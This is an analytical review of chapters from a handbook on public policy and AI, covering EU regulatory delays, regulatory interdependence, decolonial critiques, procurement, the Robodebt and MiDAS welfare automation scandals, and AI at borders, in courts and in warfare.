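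The missing standards partly justify the delay, because without them suppliers would have paid for compliance and had no agreed certificate to show their customers. The Omnibus also postponed, to August 2027, the deadline for national "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes exist partly to help companies, so their delay suggests that some of the system for applying the rules was not ready. On balance, the episode supports the general idea that competition drives European AI policy, but weakens the idea that Europe competes through strict rules. December 2027 will be a better test, because if the standards exist by then and legislators postpone the duties again, they probably regard the duties as a burden rather than a competitive advantage.

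Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold offer a rival explanation, in which the EU could have been sincere about its rules and still retreated. They model regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate a harm, companies comply or evade, the government enforces harder or tolerates the evasion, and companies may finally leave the market. Companies can also capture the regulator along the way, so that it acts in their interest. Lancieri and his colleagues think the French company Mistral has partly done this in the EU, and note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

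The timing is consistent with this account. Lancieri and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that America's turn to deregulation had raised the stakes for stricter governments and that the EU had yet to respond. The Omnibus proposal came that November. The timing alone doesn't prove that companies caused the proposal, but researchers could check whether its amendments follow particular firms' requests more closely than they follow the Draghi report. There is some evidence that companies influence how the rules are later applied. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* summarises a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who found that technology companies help to implement the rules that bind them.

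### Rule makers and rule takers

Unlike the EU, most governments can't hope that companies will adapt to their laws, according to Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam. In chapter 19, *Regulatory interdependence in AI* (2024), he argues that what a government can achieve depends heavily on what the United States, China and the EU do. Most jurisdictions therefore end up as "rule takers", whatever legal authority they have at home. He set out three forms of this interdependence in an earlier essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Regulatory Interdependence in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

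| Form | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination problem | Governments may want the same thing but write incompatible rules | AI systems from two countries can't work together |
| Competitive dynamics | One government wants stricter rules than its rivals | A bank that may not trade shares with AI loses business to foreign banks |
| Indirect spillover | Policy abroad has effects that a government objects to | An authoritarian state develops tools of repression, which then spread to others |

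How freely a government can regulate AI depends on the issue. Mügge suggests considering how much foreign cooperation a goal needs and how much it costs to be stricter than other countries. A small country can require its own banks to explain loan scores, because it can enforce the rule on them and the rule costs domestic and foreign lenders the same. The same country will struggle to check whether a foreign developer trained its model on illegitimate data. And if it makes consent rules for medical data very demanding, its developers will have to compete with products from places without such rules.

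In this account, a small state follows rules made elsewhere for some purposes and is sovereign for others, which is more hopeful than the chapter's general conclusion. According to the essay, second-tier powers even have "a bit of leverage" because the US and China both court them.

That leverage may not help much when a powerful state restricts the trade in AI, which Mügge says governments may do to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. Suppose a health ministry in a third country wants to run a Chinese model on its own servers so that patients' records stay in the country. If the Chinese government controlled the export of such models but not online access to them, the ministry would need its permission to obtain the model. The ministry could still send the records to a Chinese company's servers, but it would have less control over them. It could also keep using a model it had already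 downloaded, but the Chinese government would decide whether it could get a newer one.

Countries can also benefit from rules made elsewhere. When the EU required a common charger, Apple switched to USB-C worldwide, and customers outside the EU benefited without their governments doing anything. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. It seems weaker for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media, according to *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025), and if a company postpones its European launch, other countries have no European safeguards to inherit.

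### The colonial reading

Mügge attributes dependence to inequalities in economic power and technological strength. In chapter 15, *Decolonial critique in AI policy-making and policy analysis*, Catriona Gray asks where those inequalities came from. According to the work she reviews, colonialism helped make AI possible and still shapes the conditions under which companies produce it. Her essay *Between Knowledge and Value* describes the global production of data as exploitation, extraction and pushing harm onto others. Speakers at a 2026 African conference made similar complaints. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) lists exploitative content moderation work, data harvesting, ecological damage and growing dependence on a few cloud companies among the burdens that fall disproportionately on the Global South.

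Gray wants analysts to use more ways of recognising harm. An ordinary audit of the benefits office's software would count wrong decisions and compare them across groups of claimants. A decolonial analyst might also consider the worker abroad who labelled the training documents and the community whose water cools the data centre, and might ask whose idea of a normal household the form reflects. This makes the assessment fuller but harder to finish, since a regulator needs a way to decide which harms a supplier is responsible for.

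Gray also calls for a more critical account of the state. States collect data, buy AI systems and decide which people to watch, yet much writing on AI regulation casts them as the public's protector against companies. Critics often accuse governments in the Global South of copying rules from elsewhere. Adekemi Omotubora and Subhajit Basu wrote chapter 17, "Decoding and reimagining AI governance beyond colonial shadows". In a separate blog post, *Challenging the Coloniality in Global AI Regulation Frameworks* (2024), they argue that many of these governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's without adapting them to local law, culture and economic conditions. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, makes a similar charge of "normative mimicry" against emerging African frameworks, using the African Union's continental AI strategy as a case. Sally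 Brooks's chapter 16, "The platformisation of global development", extends the subject to development policy.

For a doctoral thesis, Hassan (2022) did fieldwork on a Canadian aid programme and African start-ups in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria. He found that African specialists remain shut out of the main centres of AI innovation despite Western efforts to include them. But he also concluded that AI governance in Africa can be understood as an experiment in state-building, in which African governments have aims of their own. A minister who copies a European law may, for example, want one that foreign investors recognise.

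Dependence alone is poor evidence for the colonial reading, because former colonial powers depend on the same companies. Neither a British nor a Kenyan benefits office can inspect Amazon's servers. Comparing former colonies with other countries of similar size and income would provide stronger evidence. If both groups got the same terms from suppliers and were equally likely to copy foreign laws, market power would explain the pattern and colonial history would add little. Researchers could also check whether labelling work goes to former colonies more often than wages, language and internet access would predict.

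Gray's supporters could fairly reply that colonial rule helped cause the low incomes and spread the languages. A study that holds these constant removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. Researchers would therefore have to trace particular institutions, such as a land register or a legal code, from the colonial period into present systems. If they repeatedly found that the link ended at independence, that would count against the colonial reading.

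### Procurement

A government that can't change the world market for AI can still decide what to buy. In chapter 18, *Procurement and Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes that public bodies must often rely on private firms for AI, and concludes that contracts with those firms can be an important defence against bad uses. He thinks careful contracts can solve some transparency problems and help with fairness and accountability.

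The benefits office could refuse to sign unless the supplier discloses how the score works, lets an outside auditor test it, keeps a log of every change and hands over all records if the contract ends. A claimant's lawyer would then be less likely to hear that the method is a trade secret. The office can write these terms now, before the AI Act's duties apply in December 2027. But a small office that needs one of three cloud companies has little bargaining power to get strong terms.

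In 2018 the public learned that New Orleans police had been using predictive software from the data company Palantir to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council, and council members did not know the partnership existed. Starting from this case, Johnson, Silva, Heidari and colleagues interviewed nineteen employees of seven American cities for *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (2025). They found that cities also acquire AI through small purchases on a government card, university partnerships, free tools such as ChatGPT, and new features that vendors add to existing products without telling anyone.

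Johnson and her colleagues conclude that most guidance on responsible AI procurement doesn't apply to the majority of acquisitions, because it was written for competitive tenders. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish that this is true of a majority, but they show that this gap in the guidance extends well beyond gifts. Some of the cities had already closed part of the gap by sending every software acquisition through their IT staff, while others let police, fire and school departments manage their own.

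Coglianese's claim holds more narrowly. Contracts can secure transparency when the buyer negotiates and someone involved knows what to ask for. New Orleans's rules depended on the price of a purchase. A rule requiring review of any system that affects residents, whatever its price, would have covered the Palantir deal. It would be less effective when a vendor adds a scoring feature to software the city bought five years earlier, because by then the staff may be unable to work without the software.

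## What happens when governments use AI: welfare, borders, courts and war

Part IV of the *Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence* covers how governments use AI technologies. Chapter 27, Sleep and Redden's *Reimagining failed automation*, is about two systems that welfare agencies built to catch overpayment and fraud: Australia's Online Compliance Intervention, better known as Robodebt, and the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Both agencies accused people on weak evidence, took their money and left them to prove their innocence.

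### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a claimant earns in each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services checked claimants' own reports against tax office income figures, which covered longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that the department used income averaging, which meant spreading each figure evenly over the period it covered and treating the result as the person's fortnightly income.

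An invented example shows how it goes wrong. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next thirteen on benefits, earning nothing. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$300 in a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns to her | A$500 | A$500 |
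| Correct cut to her benefit | None, as she wasn't claiming | A$0 |
| Cut after averaging | None, as she wasn't claiming | A$100 |

Over thirteen fortnights the false cuts add up to a debt of A$1,300 that she doesn't owe, even though she reported her income correctly and the tax office had the right annual total. If she had been on benefits all year, averaging would have worked in her favour. The correct cut would be A$350 in each of the thirteen fortnights she worked, or A$4,550, but averaging gives A$100 in all 26, or A$2,600. In this simple version, the false debts fall on people who move between work and benefits during the year. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because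 the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

If a claimant couldn't explain the discrepancy, the department decided that she owed the money. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, even though the department had the power to demand these records itself. Meanwhile, the department could deduct the debt from later benefits, seize tax refunds or take money from bank accounts.

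The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from approximately 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. A person could still owe money that the government had claimed unlawfully. The settlement has a category for people whose debts, once officials recalculated them properly, were at least as large as the sum the government had taken.

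Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of Australian social services, puts the share of Robodebt errors that tribunals corrected at 0.05%. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month claimants began a class action. They settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The royal commission, which reported in 2023, then made public thousands of documents suggesting that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Two claimants used the documents to reopen the case, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The Australian broadcaster SBS called it the largest class action settlement in the country's history, with about 125,000 registered claimants to share it.

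People can choose a fixed A$1,750 without further proof if the government took more from them than they owed. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, must show that the debt harmed them to get A$1,000. Anyone with a larger claim can submit evidence for individual assessment, but *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia's official guide for claimants, lists mid-2028 as the expected start of those payments. One claimant objected that people in severe hardship could not have collected medical records at the time, so the settlement again made victims find old paperwork. Asking for evidence is better justified this time because the fund is finite and the claims differ greatly.

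### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused people of fraud using MiDAS, a system it programmed with logic trees, which are chains of fixed if-then rules. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a claimant could be found to have committed fraud for failing to return a questionnaire or picking certain multiple-choice answers. Some claimants never saw the agency's messages. Teddy Broe, whose case appears in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), had stopped checking his online account because he was no longer claiming benefits.

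Those who did get the messages might not learn what they were accused of doing. In May 2014 the agency sent Lillian Scott six documents on one day, under four case numbers. Two alleged fraud. In one of these, the agency said her actions showed she had "intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but did not name the actions. The penalty for some kinds of unemployment fraud in Michigan is four times the sum involved. Nine years later, in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that this notice violated her right to due process and gave her thirty days to appeal against the accusation.

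Answering promptly didn't necessarily help either. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency seized his tax refund while his case was open. The agency later accepted that he had been entitled to every payment and returned the money.

State officials reviewed the fraud findings twice. Most accounts of MiDAS repeat the figure from the first review. The Court of Appeals attributes that figure to the state's Auditor General. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the second review, which covered every finding between October 2013 and August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

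| Review | Fraud findings examined | Share wrong or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Over 22,000 | 93% |
| Full review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, computer and then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review implies that officials reversed about 70% of the fraud findings. The agency said that in most of these cases the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The agency was judging its own work and had an interest in reaching this conclusion. If it is correct, MiDAS was often right about the overpayment but wrong about fraud. That is still a serious mistake, because the law punishes fraud much more heavily than an unintentional overpayment.

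The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, a month before Bauserman sued. It later committed to its new practices in an agreement in a separate federal case, announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). It also began refunding $20.8 million. The Supreme Court ruled only in 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. When a judge approved the settlement in January 2024, it covered about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). By then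 some of the victims had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### Austerity and the politics of care

Sleep and Redden argue that both failures grew out of austerity and a neoliberal, punitive approach to welfare, in which the state treats claimants as suspects and a source of savings. The Australian evidence for this is strong. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new Social Services Minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Government lawyers had already warned that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly earnings, and Morrison had signed a document mentioning the need for new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The royal commission, which the Federal Court quotes at length, described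 a drive for savings and a sense of pressure that spread down through the departments.

The evidence for Michigan is more circumstantial. Carr describes a state in financial trouble after the 2008 crisis, whose unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. But the Auditor General had also found that the agency might be failing to detect millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, problems that even a generous government would have had to address.

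Bad administration is a rival explanation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them about matters such as showing ministers legal advice and co-operating with the ombudsman. A government with no interest in austerity could fail at these. But bad administration doesn't explain very well why Robodebt lasted. The commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, yet it ran for almost three more years. In that time the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, used information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism. An honest mistake in a formula would probably have been corrected sooner unless people in government wanted the money or feared the embarrassment.

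Sleep and Redden propose a politics of care as an alternative. It would put people's needs first, promote their health and well-being, and recognise that everyone depends on others. In practice, they want design justice (giving affected people a leading part in designing a system), outside criticism, rigorous review, equality impact assessments and rights of refusal. In the invented case above, the department might get the woman's payslips from her employer before writing to her. If she refused an automated assessment, an official would have to calculate the amount by hand.

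The royal commission recommended some similar measures without using the theory, including language that doesn't shame people, more face-to-face help and more social workers. It also recommended that officials not collect a debt while it is disputed, unless a law expressly allows it. A similar rule in Michigan would have protected Bauserman's tax refund. Any government could adopt these measures, whatever it thinks of neoliberalism, though staff who also have a savings target may find ways to avoid following them. The politics of care is less helpful for dealing with deliberate fraud. Dishonest claimants would use a right of refusal as readily as honest ones, so the agency would need enough staff to investigate both.

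### Are these cases about AI, and are they typical?

The income-averaging system used simple arithmetic, and MiDAS followed rules that people had written. Neither learned from data, so a sceptic could treat both as evidence about bad rules rather than AI. *The Automated Welfare State* partly supports this view: "Automation as such has not been the issue". It blames a rush into digital services and failures of governance, design, ethics and law.

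Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, answer the sceptic by using the term "algorithmic decision making", which covers any system to which officials hand over all or part of a decision. Their British examples are the Home Office's rule-based immigration software and a machine learning model that assesses risk in benefit claims. As with the benefits office's fixed scoring formula, a claimant would notice no difference between rules and machine learning, and a narrower term would leave the most notorious failures out of the discussion.

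The technique does affect how easily anyone can find an error. A law student could have spotted the flaw in Robodebt's averaging in an afternoon. *The Automated Welfare State* describes a Flemish tool that learned from large data sets to predict long-term unemployment, and that was 2.6 times as likely to misclassify foreign-born jobseekers as high-risk. Finding that kind of error takes an algorithmic audit. The same study uses Paul Henman's ranking of risk, in which software that recognises patterns is the least dangerous, software that sorts people is worse and software that predicts is worst. The ranking leaves out what a government does with the result, which is important because Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people without predicting anything. A modern language model can read a pile of payslips and work out each fortnight's income, which would correct the arithmetic, but officials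 would still decide who has to find the payslips.

The two disasters Sleep and Redden describe, like Paul and Braun's examples, can't show how often automation fails. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that earlier digital systems in Australia brought considerable savings and guarded against the worst errors while the government was cutting experienced staff. The 93% figure is a share of MiDAS's fraud findings, so the share of all claims it handled wrongly must have been lower.

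Nobody yet knows what effects automation usually has. Mark and Morison report that scholars disagree and that public records are poor. In the Netherlands, for example, the public register lists only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies reported. The best available comparison may come from Michigan's own review, in which 44% of decisions involving an investigator were reversed, compared with 85% of those without one. But the cases that reached investigators may have been different to begin with, and a 44% reversal rate is weak support for human review. Agencies could get a better answer by having independent officials redo a random sample of automated and manual decisions.

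Disasters are, however, the right cases to study to find out whether safeguards work. Australia had government lawyers, an appeals tribunal, an ombudsman and a free press, and Robodebt still ran for four years.

### Borders, courts and weapons

Petra Molnar's chapter 23, on border control and migration, is subtitled "techno-racism and exclusion at digital borders". Someone wrongly flagged by software at a border is usually in a weaker position than an Australian benefits claimant, because she may be abroad, can't vote against the government responsible, and may never learn that it used software. Mark and Morison count Britain's AI for spousal visas among the widely cited failures. The EU's AI Act treats several border uses as high-risk, including tools that help officials examine asylum applications. The Digital Omnibus therefore delayed the duties for these uses in 2026, as it did for much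 of the software used in policing, which Mareile Kaufmann covers in chapter 22. To show that a border system is racist in its effects, researchers would need to compare error rates for travellers with similar records, and they depend on governments for the data.

In chapter 24, Juan David Gutiérrez appraises the use of large language models in judicial decisions. Courts eventually gave the victims of Robodebt and MiDAS a remedy, so an unreliable tool in a court adds errors of its own and also weakens the means of correcting others. Lillian Scott could show that the agency had given her no reasons, but a language model can write fluent reasons for almost any outcome, and a losing party might not be able to tell that no judge had thought about her case. A judge who uses a language model only to search the files, and checks what it finds, avoids most of this danger.

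Mark and Morison compared policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and found that the United States, the EU and China had all moved towards softer AI regulation since 2024, although they describe the problem differently. The United States describes it as a lack of innovation, the EU as a lack of trust and China as a threat to stability. Mark and Morison also wrote chapter 25, with Tomás McInerney, on regulating automated decisions in the justice system. Its title includes the question "What is the problem?"

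Chapter 21, by Ingvild Bode and Guangyu Qiao-Franco, is about "contested conceptions of human control" in warfare. Many governments agree in general that people should control the use of force. But in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, a policy note for an international commission that the Dutch government set up, Bode (2025) argues that military practice has been lowering the standard of human control for decades. About 89 states operate air defence systems, which engineers began to automate in the 1960s because people react too slowly to incoming missiles. Operators now mostly watch, then suddenly have a few seconds to approve or stop an attack. They may not understand what the system is doing or why.

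Bode links these difficulties to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two cases of friendly fire in Iraq in 2003. Such events have several causes, and a crew with older equipment might have made the same mistakes. Her point about control is still convincing, because an operator with two seconds and no independent information can do little more than agree. She also cites a case whose basic facts are disputed. A UN panel reported that in 2020 forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a drone that explodes on its target, to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out the drone's missions, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

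### Work, care and cities

The remaining chapters cover services where AI affects staff as much as the public. Robert Donoghue and colleagues compare how the United States and China regulate AI at work. Kate Hamblin, who co-wrote the chapter on social care in England, had earlier described in *Technology in care systems* (Hamblin, 2022) how robots meant to save labour turned care workers into "machine babysitters". Jenny Krutzinna writes on child protection, where missing a case can be as terrible as a false accusation. On healthcare, Mirjam Pot and Barbara Prainsack want to move governance beyond the "ethics bubble". Ilia Antenucci and Fran Meissner trace urban policy from the "smart city" to "Amazon Inc. urbanism".
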